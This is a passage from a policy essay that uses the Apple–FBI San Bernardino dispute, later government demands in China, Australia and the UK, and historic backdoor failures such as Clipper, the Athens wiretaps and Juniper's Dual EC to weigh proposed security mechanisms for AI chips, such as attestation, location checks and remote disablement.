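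Chipmakers have one advantage that Apple lacked. The FBI had Farook's phone and could load software over a cable. A government worried about chips in a foreign data centre usually cannot get at them, and the operator is unlikely to install firmware designed to shut the data centre down. Special firmware for one device is therefore not much use against the chips that governments worry about most, unless those chips can already receive commands or depend on a licence that can expire. This helps explain why the chip proposals go straight to the fourth demand.

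A vendor may remove an ability that no law requires it to keep, as Apple did with iOS 8, but it cannot lawfully remove one that a statute requires. If a statute requires every exported chip to be able to report its location, exporting a chip that cannot do so is illegal. A chipmaker that wants to refuse by redesigning its product has to do so before the rule takes effect, and even then the rule can require it to restore the ability in the next generation of chips.

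## Whether access for one government leads to access for all

Apple's 2016 warning that the San Bernardino order would set a precedent contained three predictions that people on both sides often treated as one. The first was that the US government might want help with more phones. The second was that it might want more than passcode guessing, such as a phone's location or the use of its microphone. The third was that other governments might demand whatever access the US received.

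Cook's letter covered only the US government. In it, Apple warned that the tool could be reused on other phones and that the same legal power could extend to intercepting messages, reading health and financial records, tracking a phone, or turning on its camera. Nine days later, Apple's lawyers told Judge Pym that other countries would also demand the tool once it existed.

### More phones

The FBI was almost certain to ask Apple for help with more phones. Apple already knew of a dozen other devices that federal prosecutors wanted opened, and state prosecutors had their own. Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said that February that his office alone had about 175 iPhones it could not get into. Comey told the House Judiciary Committee on 1 March that the FBI held many more, according to Government Technology.

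A week before the hearing, Comey said the case was "unlikely to be a trailblazer". In front of the committee, he accepted that a final ruling would be "potentially precedential", which Fortune's *Apple, FBI Face Off Before Congress on iPhone Encryption* (2016) treated as a slight change of position.

The House Judiciary Committee's *The Encryption Tightrope* (2016) suggests there was more than a slight chance that a win for the FBI against Apple would lead to more such demands. Bob Goodlatte, the chairman, asked whether the FBI and other agencies would then seek the same help in many other cases. "Sure, potentially," replied FBI director James Comey, because other courts would look to the ruling for guidance even though it would not bind them. John Conyers, the senior Democrat, asked whether the FBI would return to court over other devices. Comey said it would if the All Writs Act allowed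 it. He also expected many more rulings like the one issued in Brooklyn the day before the hearing, since police all over the country had the same problem.

Comey did give one reason to expect fewer requests. He thought the San Bernardino technique would soon be of little use because, from the iPhone 6 onwards, there was no "door" that Apple could stop guarding. This was wrong, or at least overstated, because Apple could still replace the firmware that protected the newer phones.

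In its last brief, Apple quoted Comey as saying that the broader question went "far beyond phones", and treated this as an admission that the case was not about a single iPhone. Apple read too much into the remark, because Comey was talking about the general conflict between privacy and public safety. But Apple had little need of the quotation, because what Comey had told Goodlatte and Conyers already supported its point.

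The FBI kept running into locked phones. It said it had failed to get into nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 financial year. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that the bureau had counted some devices several times and that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. In January 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, publicly asked Apple to help open two iPhones belonging to a gunman who had killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Apple again refused to write new software, and the FBI got into the phones by itself four months later.

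None of this shows that repeat requests would have been wrong. Each would have come with a warrant, and Comey said it was good that courts learn from each other's rulings. Someone who thinks the order for Farook's phone was justified has no obvious reason to object to a hundred similar orders, unless the danger grows with the number of orders.

### Bigger demands

The tool for Farook's phone would have guessed passcodes. It could not have tracked or listened to anyone, and Apple's engineers would have had to start almost from scratch to write software that could. Only the legal theory would have applied to both kinds of software. If a court can make Apple sign software that defeats a passcode, perhaps it can also make Apple sign software that turns on a microphone. Conyers told the hearing that the government's claim had no limiting principle, much as Orenstein had ruled in Brooklyn.

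Congress's detailed wiretap rules set at least one limit, though. Investigators have to meet stricter conditions to listen to a live conversation than to search a phone. A win for the FBI would have helped a prosecutor who wanted a microphone switched on, but the prosecutor would still have had to meet those conditions.

No US court is publicly known to have ordered Apple to write surveillance software since 2016. This is weak evidence on whether Cook was right, because he warned about what would follow if the FBI won, and the FBI never got its ruling.

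### How access would spread between governments

Apple's warning about foreign governments is the most relevant to anyone who sells a product worldwide, and it needs the most argument. It rests on three premises:

1. Building the tool proves that the vendor can build it, so the vendor can no longer tell other governments that it can't.
2. Other governments have power over the vendor, through their laws or because the vendor needs their market.
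3. A vendor that has served one government cannot refuse another that asks for the same thing.

In the San Bernardino case, building the tool would have revealed little about what Apple could do. Apple had already publicly estimated how long the work would take, so other governments could tell it was possible. Finishing the tool would have reduced the work needed for later requests, and Apple could no longer have objected to the engineering time.

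The premise about power is plainly true of some governments, because Apple can afford to leave some markets but not others. Greater China accounted for about a quarter of Apple's sales in its 2015 financial year, and Apple's suppliers assembled most of its products there. A smaller country has less leverage, but it can still fine a company, prosecute its local staff or block its services.

Nothing technical stops a vendor from serving some governments and refusing others, so the claim that it cannot is the argument's weak point. Apple would have had to sign each copy of the FBI's tool, and it could have signed for the FBI and refused to sign for anyone else. The difficulty would have been justifying that choice. Apple could have said that it obeys only independent courts, or only courts in its home country, but a government with enough leverage does not have to accept that. Whether a vendor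 can refuse therefore depends on its bargaining strength with each government. The answer should differ between governments, and Apple's dealings with China, Australia and the UK suggest that it does.

### Apple's concessions in China

A Chinese cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 requires many companies to keep Chinese users' data inside China. On 28 February 2018 Apple handed the operation of its mainland Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to GCBD, a company in Guizhou province. GCBD still runs the service and stores customers' photos, documents and other iCloud data in China, according to Apple's privacy statement as reported in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by a volunteer privacy community.

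Reuters reported at the time that Apple would also store the encryption keys to Chinese accounts in China for the first time, so Chinese authorities could ask for data through their own legal system instead of American courts. Apple said that it had argued against the requirement and lost, and that closing iCloud in China would have served its customers worse. It also said that it had built no backdoor and would keep control of the keys. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the keys were in a Chinese data centre where state employees ran the computers. Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users' data in China.

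China's demand differed from the FBI's because Apple already held the keys to ordinary iCloud accounts and so did not have to write a tool for breaking into phones. Instead, it had to move data and keys to where the Chinese state could reach them more easily. Apple had opposed this but gave way, which is good evidence that a government can use market power to win concessions. The case does little to show that one government's access leads to another's, because China relied on its own law and had no American tool to cite.

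In December 2015, two months before the San Bernardino order, China passed a counter-terrorism law that obliges technology companies to help with decryption. An official of the Chinese parliament told reporters that other major countries did basically the same. A ruling for the FBI would have made that claim easier to defend. But China passed the law without waiting for one, so foreign examples seem to have been useful mainly for answering critics.

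The 2018 concession also did not oblige Apple to offer every other government the same arrangement. Apple kept running iCloud itself elsewhere, and in late 2022 it began offering customers stronger encryption for their backups.

### Australia's assistance law

In December 2018 Australia's parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act, which covers almost any company whose devices or online services Australians use. The act lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help or order it to use an ability it already has. The attorney-general can also issue a technical capability notice, which orders the company to build a new ability.

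The act forbids any demand for a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. The ban does not cover a weakness that the company introduces only into devices connected with a particular person, unless it is likely to endanger other people's information. In 2016, American prosecutors and Apple argued over almost the same question, whether software for one phone endangered the rest.

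Australia appears to have borrowed a legal design from the UK. Its strongest order has the same name as an order in the UK's Investigatory Powers Act, which became law two years earlier. A government can copy another's statute even if no vendor has built anything, so this kind of spread is harder for Apple to prevent by refusing a court order.

The law's practical effect on Apple is unclear. The Australian government's reports for the first two years list only voluntary requests by police and crime agencies, and nobody has publicly shown that Australia forced Apple to open a phone. But the act makes it an offence to reveal most notices, and the public figures exclude the intelligence agencies, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

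### The UK notice of January 2025

The UK's demand came closest to what Apple had feared. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to keep or build the ability to give the authorities access to data. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported, based on court documents, that the notice covered iCloud users anywhere in the world.

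The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection (ADP), the stronger encryption Apple had introduced in 2022. By default, Apple keeps the keys to customers' iCloud backups in its data centres, so it can decrypt the backups when it receives a warrant. If a customer turns on ADP, only the customer's devices hold the keys to backups, photos, notes and most other data, though Apple still keeps the keys to mail, contacts and calendars.

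According to documents that Computer Weekly obtained, the notice covered the interception of communications and several kinds of stored data, and required Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable". The government had confirmed none of this, and the court intended to hear a related case on "assumed facts", so the documents may not match the notice exactly. If they are roughly right, the demand was far broader than the FBI's request for help with one phone. However, the UK made it under a law that Parliament passed in 2016, not by widening an earlier American demand.

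The Washington Post reported the notice on 7 February, and Apple began withdrawing ADP in the UK before the end of the month. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, Apple had said earlier that it would rather withdraw services from the country than weaken its customers' security.

Whether Apple refused or complied depends on which users you consider. Computer Weekly describes Apple as withdrawing ADP instead of complying. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, considers that Apple effectively complied, because without ADP it can read British customers' backups again. Both are partly right, because Apple refused to create access to the accounts of ADP users in other countries but gave the UK much of what it wanted at home. New British customers lost the protection without Apple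 having to write any new tool.

### Pressure from Washington

The notice soon became a diplomatic problem. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review in February 2025. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". In July a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office would basically have to back down, because the dispute had annoyed the US vice-president.

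On 19 August Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for what she called a "back door" into Americans' encrypted data. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued Apple a new notice in September, this time limited to British users. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing the UK to withdraw the order.

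American pressure seems to have narrowed the demand without ending it. Gabbard had objected to British access to Americans' data, and a notice confined to British users largely met that objection. Privacy International points out that the public doesn't know who counts as a British user. The term could cover British citizens abroad, foreigners living in the UK, or anyone in the country.

This is evidence on whether a vendor can serve some governments and refuse others. With US help, Apple seems to have kept the UK from accessing most of its foreign customers' encrypted data while giving way on new customers in Britain. A country without a powerful ally inside the vendor or backing it could not expect the same protection for its citizens.

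The outcome also depended on a leak. The law bars Apple from discussing a notice without permission. Two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, wrote in 2026 that the UK had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice-president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. If the Post had not learned of the original notice, Apple could not have appealed to the public as Cook did in 2016, and American officials might have taken longer to object.

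### The tribunal case

Apple challenged the original notice in early 2025 before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about UK surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal disclosed that Apple had brought the case and that it concerned technical capability notices. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had started their own case with two individuals.

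The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October 2025 because of a "change in circumstances". Apple and the Home Office had agreed to the dismissal, days after the reports of a new notice. Bernard Keenan, a specialist in surveillance law at University College London, told Computer Weekly that the two sides might have reached an arrangement, and that Apple may have thought it would lose a challenge to an order limited to British users.

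If there was an arrangement, it did not last, and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, summarising the Financial Times, describes the claim as a challenge to the notice for UK users.

The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed, arguing that doing so would damage national security. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) rejected this argument on 19 November and stated publicly that Apple had received a notice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice. The judges also noted that anyone could find out whether it existed by asking Google's chatbot.

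The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and it has not published the terms. One of Apple's five grounds of challenge is that the power cannot reach interception outside the UK, which suggests that the power's geographic reach is still in dispute even if the current notice is narrower. Another is that the government cannot use the power to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on that ground, the UK would need a new law to stop vendors from selling encryption they cannot undo. If it loses, the government could probably prevent any large company from offering such encryption in the UK.

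The tribunal expects to hear the case in the first half of 2027. The campaigners' case was due in December 2026, but all the parties agreed this was no longer practical.

New customers in the UK still could not turn on ADP in late November 2026. People who already use it will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, though Apple has set no deadline. A government spokesperson said after the ruling that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That reasonably describes ordinary iCloud accounts, but for accounts with ADP, Apple would have to regain an ability it deliberately gave up.

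### Did refusing the FBI make a difference?

The main objection to the precedent argument is that Apple refused the FBI and other governments demanded access anyway. The UK government had published a draft of its Investigatory Powers Act in November 2015, a month before the San Bernardino attack. China's cybersecurity law and Australia's assistance law came later, but neither depended on the FBI winning. These governments had their own reasons to want access and the legal power to demand it.

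Apple's defenders can reply that refusing one government helps a vendor resist the next. Courts and ministers find it easier to overrule a vendor that has a way in and won't use it than one that has never built a way in and can say it is unable to comply. Apple still tells the British public that it has never built a backdoor or master key to any of its products. It could hardly say so if its engineers had been producing signed files for the FBI since 2016.

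The reply is right that "we cannot" is a better answer, but it overstates how much the refusal contributed to Apple's being able to give it. Apple could not read ADP accounts because it had designed ADP that way in 2022. It might have done the same after helping the FBI, as it strengthened its phones in 2014 after years of unlocking older ones. The UK notice was also aimed at precisely this defence, which answers a warrant for one person's data but not an order to build the product so that the vendor has access.

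The defence still had some value, because it left the UK with no narrow way to get access. If Apple had kept a way into individual ADP accounts, British police could have served it one warrant at a time, and few people in Washington would have noticed. Instead the Home Office had to demand a change to a product that Americans also used, which led to American opposition. This is probably the best argument that a vendor gains by being unable to unlock accounts, even when it cannot stop governments from demanding that ability.

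The record shows that refusing one government's demand, as Apple did in 2016, does not necessarily prevent demands from others. It cannot show whether Apple would have faced more demands, faced them sooner, or found them harder to resist if it had complied, because nobody can observe how the following ten years would have gone.

No other government is known to have obtained the San Bernardino tool from Apple, but there are competing explanations for this. From 2018, police forces could buy GrayKey and similar devices for getting into iPhones, so many had less need to ask Apple. Governments may also have made demands that never leaked.

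BlackBerry offers a rough comparison. In August 2010 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates threatened to block the phones' messaging services unless the authorities could monitor them. Within days of reports that the manufacturer, Research In Motion, had reached a deal with Saudi Arabia, India also set the company a deadline. The company insisted that it had offered all governments whatever it gave to one. That is close to what Apple predicted, since a vendor known to have accommodated one government felt it had to promise the others equal treatment. But India had been pressing the company since 2008, so the Saudi deal may have affected only the timing of India's deadline.

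## Whether built-in access becomes a target for attackers

Apple worried about thieves as well as governments. If it built a way into iPhones for the FBI, criminals and foreign spies would try to get hold of it. This target argument has four premises:

1. The tool or key will be in use often enough to be exposed.
2. Someone will steal, copy or misuse it.
3. The harm will reach devices that had nothing to do with the original case.
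4. That harm will outweigh the benefit to investigators.

The "master key" comparison in Cook's letter for Apple supports the third premise because it describes how much damage a thief could do, but it gives no reason to expect a theft. Apple never built the tool, so the best evidence on whether theft is likely comes from products that had built-in access.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, a chip that would encrypt phone calls strongly but still allow wiretaps. Each chip had its own key. The government would keep a copy, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone.

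At the start of every call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held the chip's serial number, the key for that call encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum, which is a short number computed from other data so the receiver can detect a bad block. Police who had recorded a call would read the serial number, get the two halves of the chip's key from the agencies, and use them to recover the key for the call.

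The scheme only worked if callers sent a genuine block, so the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had checked one. But it didn't have the other chip's key, so it could only check the block's checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, the only company to make a full product with Clipper, realised that a caller could keep trying random blocks until one passed. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls testing this successfully on a sample card that the National Security Agency (NSA) had given him. The receiving chip would accept the call, and the police would be unable to decrypt it.

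The government's standards agency, NIST, played down the flaw in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that the search took 28 minutes, too long for a phone call, and that a criminal would find it easier to use another product. It also stressed that the flaw exposed nobody's messages.

That last point is correct, and it limits what we can conclude from Clipper. Opponents of built-in access still cite the chip, as Nvidia did in 2025, but its flaw was in the design and helped users evade police surveillance. There is no public evidence that anyone stole the government's keys. Blaze thought the growing collection of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers, but the scheme was abandoned before that could be tested.

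### The Athens wiretaps

A case in Greece ten years later was much closer to what Apple feared. Phone companies build a tapping function into their networks to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. On the Ericsson switches that Vodafone Greece used, this function had two parts. Software inside the switch copied a call and sent the copy to the police. Separate management software recorded each warrant, so that an auditor could compare the warrants with the taps that were running. As Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair*, Vodafone received the tapping software in an upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management software, so its network could tap calls without leaving the usual record.

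In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders began installing code on Vodafone's switches. The code, about 6,500 lines according to investigators' later reconstruction, turned on the tapping function, hid itself from technicians and sent copies of calls to prepaid mobile phones. The intruders tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and some peace activists. Nobody noticed until January 2005, when the intruders updated their code and accidentally stopped some customers' text messages from getting through.

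Vodafone then made the culprits harder to catch. It removed the code within days of learning about it, which alerted the culprits. It later wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed one site's visitor logbooks on the normal schedule. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million.

It is still uncertain who did it. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reported that Greece had issued an arrest warrant for a CIA officer who had worked at the US embassy. Investigators had found that a SIM card from one of the prepaid phones had also been used in a phone registered to the embassy. A former senior US intelligence official told the outlet that the NSA had set up the taps to watch for terrorists during the Olympics, with the Greek government's approval, and had secretly turned them back on afterwards. The NSA's director at the time would not discuss it.

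If that account is right, the Greek government let an ally use the access for one purpose, and the ally used it against the government itself. This would be misuse more than theft, but the second premise covers both. The Intercept also described a 2012 NSA presentation on exploiting other countries' wiretapping systems. The presentation listed Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt as countries of interest. So at least one very capable agency sought access that other governments had built for their police.

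Vodafone, the operator, was the main weak point because it ran a tapping function without the records that would have exposed abuse. Ericsson deserves some of the blame for supplying the tapping function separately from the record-keeping.

### "Keys Under Doormats" and the Juniper firewalls

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists including Blaze, gives general reasons to expect failures like these. The paper is about proposals to guarantee police access to all encrypted data.

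The 2015 paper "Keys Under Doormats" raised three objections to guaranteed police access to encrypted messages. First, it would undo good security practice. Many modern systems make a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last year's messages. If the police must be able to read old messages, someone has to keep the old keys or a way to recover them. Second, access features make systems more complicated and so more prone to mistakes, which the secrecy around police methods makes harder for outsiders to find. Third, whoever holds the keys becomes a valuable target for attackers. The paper cited the then-recent theft of millions of people's background-check records from the US government's personnel office, which had strong reasons to protect them.

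The point about deleted keys has little to do with Farook's phone, because its data was already stored under a key that depended on the processor. The worries about complexity and valuable targets do apply. An example of both came to light a month after the paper appeared in a journal.

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and government agencies used the firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. A VPN needs unpredictable numbers to make its keys, and since 2008 Juniper had generated them with Dual EC, an algorithm designed by the NSA. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reverse-engineers the firmware to find out what had gone wrong.

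Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is not practical. The generator keeps a secret number, s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, and then uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret. Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

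From a single output, that person can work out the next secret and predict every number that follows. The output leaves out only 2 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, so there are 65,536 possibilities to try. Juniper's firewalls sent one of these outputs openly when they set up a VPN connection, which in many cases was enough for an eavesdropper to calculate the keys.

Dual EC therefore worked like a built-in wiretap, with d as its key. Nobody outside Juniper knows whether anyone held d for the company's original Q. The attackers did not need it, because in 2012 they got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a point of their own, presumably one for which they knew d. Juniper's official software then gave them access for the next three years. The numbers generated with the new Q looked just as random as the old ones, so no test of the output could have revealed the change.

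Juniper believed it had a safeguard because it meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the pattern. But the code meant to run the second generator used a counter that another part of the program had already set to its final value, so the second generator never ran. A laboratory certified the product for government use without noticing the error.

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reported that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon made it a condition of some contracts, even though Juniper's engineers knew that some experts suspected it contained a backdoor. Its sources were three Juniper employees and a former intelligence official. Two people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed the breach on APT 5, a hacking group with links to the Chinese government.

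The same hackers also planted a master password in the firewalls, according to Bloomberg. This required no existing access feature, because anyone who can rewrite a vendor's source code can create a backdoor from nothing. Dual EC let them add one quietly by changing a few numbers, whereas building a similar mechanism from scratch would have taken extensive changes that a reviewer might have spotted. The weak points were Juniper's failure to protect its own code and a design that let an intruder take over the access mechanism by replacing those numbers.

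### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American phone companies discovered that a hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into their networks. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group to China's Ministry of State Security. Salt Typhoon compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile's staff caught the intruders early and cut a cable to get them out.

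American phone companies had wiretapping systems in their networks because a 1994 law requires them. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into several companies' networks and copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. China may have learned from it which people the United States was watching.

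The operators were again the weak point. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported that the government had been warned about a "perilous" situation in the phone networks four years earlier. But the case is weaker evidence against built-in access than people sometimes suggest, because the hackers were after call records that phone companies keep anyway, and the public doesn't know how much the wiretapping systems helped them. The break-in would have been very serious even if those systems had not existed.

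### Could Apple have guarded the tool?

In March 2016, the U.S. Department of Justice gave several replies to the argument that built-in access becomes a target for attackers. One was that many of Apple's examples of cybercrime were break-ins over a network, while the software the FBI wanted would work only on a phone that someone physically had. Someone who stole this software would still have had to steal phones one at a time, whereas the attackers in the Athens and Juniper cases could listen from a distance. An AI chip that obeys commands sent over a network would also lack the protection of requiring physical access.

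The Justice Department also said that the code never had to leave Apple. It argued that the company could protect the code as it already protected its source code and its signing key, which prosecutors called "the keys to the kingdom".

The risk of theft from the tool the FBI wanted would have added little to the existing danger that someone would steal Apple's signing key. The tool would not have worked on other phones without that key, and a foreign intelligence agency that had the key could have written its own tool.

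Attackers can steal signing keys, though nobody has publicly shown that Apple ever lost its own. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read senior US officials' email. A US government review board found in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

Apple's answer was partly about the risk to its staff. *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (Hanna, 2016), by one of Apple's lawyers, accompanied a new statement from Neuenschwander, who warned that criminals or spies might threaten the engineers who built the tool. He noted that intelligence agencies often classify the names of people with access to such tools. The Greek case offers some support for this concern. The former official who described the operation to The Intercept said that about 70 percent of the NSA's break-ins depend on human help. But spies could already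 target the Apple employees who control the signing key.

The comparison with the signing key fails because the two would be used differently. Apple uses the key constantly for updates, but its servers do this automatically and only for software Apple has already approved. If Apple unlocked phones for the police, someone would have to decide each time whether the request was genuine, and there might be thousands of requests a year from police forces across the country. A criminal could then get a phone unlocked by fooling Apple, without stealing its tools. In 2021, hackers posing as police officers sent forged emergency requests to Apple and Meta and got customers' personal details, as Bloomberg News reported the following year.

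The risk from one order, argued in public about one phone, was therefore small, but a permanent unlocking service would have created a much larger one. The strength of the argument that built-in access becomes a target for attackers depends heavily on whether Apple was right that more orders would follow, and Apple had good evidence that they would.

### Narrower designs

Some engineers think that a vendor could provide regular access without taking on so much risk. The best-known proposal came in 2018 from Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft. It would work as follows:

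1. Each phone encrypts its own passcode with the vendor's public key and stores the result.
2. Police who have the phone and a warrant make it display the encrypted passcode, which they send to the vendor.
3. The vendor decrypts the passcode with a private key that it keeps in a secure vault, and sends it back.
4. When the police use it, the phone permanently locks itself into a state where nobody can change its contents or use it normally again.

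This avoids a central collection of passcodes, requires physical possession of the phone, and makes secret searches difficult because the phone no longer works when the owner gets it back. But the vendor's private key could be used to recover the passcodes of a great many phones, and staff would need to use it constantly. Matthew Green, who worked on both *Keys Under Doormats* and the Juniper study, was among those who doubted that a vendor could do this safely.

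Eran Tromer, another computer scientist, found a more specific problem. An attacker could build a fake phone that displays the encrypted passcode of somebody else's phone. Police who seized the fake would ask the vendor to decrypt the passcode and then type it in, and the fake phone would send it to the attacker. A better design might prevent this, but Ozzie is a very experienced engineer, and his design still had the sort of mistake that *Keys Under Doormats* predicted.

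Stefan Savage, of the University of California, San Diego, published a different design the same year. Each phone would have its own access secret and would release the passcode only after someone had kept the phone physically connected for a long period, such as three days. That would make stolen access slow and hard to use in secret. Both designs rely on the phone's hardware to enforce the rules, and companies that sell unlocking tools are in the business of getting around such hardware.

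A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine heard from Ozzie and Savage before it reported in February 2018. It did not recommend for or against guaranteed access. It gave lawmakers eight questions to ask about any proposal, including how well it would serve investigators, how much it would weaken security and what it would cost. The committee also found little good data on how often encryption stops an investigation, and no reliable way to measure the added risk.

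This is a problem for anyone defending or rejecting the fourth premise. Blaze noted that US wiretaps encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 cases in 2010, and that the encryption never prevented the police from getting the evidence. But this was before phones encrypted their contents by default, and by 2017 the FBI had at least a thousand phones it couldn't open. Prosecutors in the San Bernardino case also had a sensible reply to the claim that criminals would switch to other encryption. They said wiretaps are still useful even though criminals could talk in code, because many don't.

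The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, convened a working group that reported in September 2019. The group included Jim Baker, the FBI's top lawyer during the dispute with Apple, and Susan Landau, one of the *Keys Under Doormats* group. The working group agreed to set aside the positions that nobody should even look for a way to give police access and that police cannot do their job without access to everything. It endorsed no design and saw no workable approach for messages in transit, but it thought that data stored on a phone in police custody was worth discussing further.

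One of the group's conditions was that the means of opening one phone should be useless for opening any other, with no master key. The signed file the FBI requested would have met this condition, but Apple's ability to make more such files would not. Ozzie's design would struggle to meet it because it relies on the vendor's private key, while Savage's design comes closer.

### Buying a way in

The FBI got into Farook's phone by paying an outside firm, so Apple did not have to weaken anything. Such firms look for mistakes that vendors have already made. But a government that depends on a flaw has a reason not to report it, which leaves everyone else with the same phone exposed.

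US agencies have a process for deciding whether to tell vendors about flaws. In April 2016 the FBI said it could not put its method for unlocking the San Bernardino iPhone through this process, because it had paid to use the method but had not bought the technical details. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the flaw was in software written by Mozilla, which fixed it within a couple of months without knowing that the FBI had relied on it.

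Commercial hacking tools are also worth stealing. Azimuth Security, the firm that the Post credited with opening Farook's phone, later became part of Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris. In October 2025 Trenchant's former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of hacking software that Trenchant had made only for the US government and its allies, and selling them to a Russian broker. Apple had warned that a tool of its own might end up in the wrong hands, and tools made by specialist firms carry the same risk.

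Police can misuse the tools as well. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite equipment to unlock the phones of journalists and activists, then installed spyware on some of them. Two months later, Cellebrite said it had stopped some of its Serbian customers from using its products. By then, Amnesty's researchers had traced some of the flaws involved, and Google repaired them in Android.

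The main advantage of relying on flaws to get into phones is that a vendor can repair a flaw once it finds out about it. A stolen tool that exploits it then stops working on updated phones. If the law requires the vendor to provide access, the vendor has to keep the feature even after someone has learned to abuse it, and can only try to make the abuse harder.

The trade in tools for extracting data from phones was large and well established by early 2026. Its best-known companies are Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, which now owns GrayKey. Upturn, a research group, found in 2020 that at least 2,000 US law-enforcement agencies had bought such tools. Industry documents leaked in 2024 showed that the tools could get into many phones but lagged behind the newest iPhones and software. Apple has since made extraction harder by having iPhones restart after several days without use, which puts their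 data back under stronger protection. Early in 2026 the FBI told a court that it had been unable to extract data from a Washington Post reporter's iPhone, which had Apple's strictest security setting on.

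## What chipmakers are being asked to support

AI chipmakers face a wider range of requests than Apple, which the FBI asked for one signed file. Both sides in the debate tend to use blanket terms for these requests. Supporters in Congress call them "chip security mechanisms", a term that the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined broadly enough to include a padlock on a server room. Opponents call them backdoors and kill switches.

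Chipmakers are being asked to support four different functions. With remote attestation, a chip sends a signed statement of which chip it is and what firmware it runs. Location verification checks where the chip is. Disablement by command lets someone stop or slow the chip remotely. With a renewable licence, the chip stops running if its licence expires without being renewed.

| Function | What leaves the chip | Who can act on it | What the owner loses if someone misuses it |
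|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A signed report of the chip's identity and firmware | Anyone who receives the report and can refuse to deal with the chip | Anonymity, and perhaps services that accept only approved firmware |
| Location verification | Signed replies, whose timing limits how far away the chip can be | Whoever holds the results, and any government that can demand them | Secrecy about where its data centres are |
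| Disablement by command | Nothing, except perhaps a confirmation | Whoever can sign the command | The use of its chips, at once |
| Renewable licence | A renewal request, or nothing if the operator installs licences by hand | Whoever issues the licences | The use of its chips, once the current licence runs out |

If a location check shows that a chip has gone missing, the government still has to act, for example by sending an inspector or refusing the buyer's next order. Control over a command or a licence would let the government, or a thief who gained the same control, stop the chip directly. Someone who stole a vendor's location records would learn where its customers' data centres were, which those customers would strongly object to, but the data centres would keep running.

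### How attestation works

Attestation reverses the arrangement on Farook's iPhone, where Apple signed the software and the phone checked the signature. Here the chip signs a report, and a distant computer called the verifier checks it:

1. At manufacture, the chip receives a private key of its own, in a part of the hardware that ordinary software cannot read. The maker records the matching public key.
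2. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
3. The chip signs a report containing the challenge, its identity and a digest of the firmware it started up with.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's records, checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, and checks that the digest matches firmware the maker has approved.

The fresh challenge makes an old answer useless, as the one-time number does in Apple's updates. The key stops anyone from using ordinary software to imitate a chip that isn't there. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, describes the chip's key as impossible to extract and its signature as impossible to forge. The signature is impossible to forge only if the key can't be extracted.

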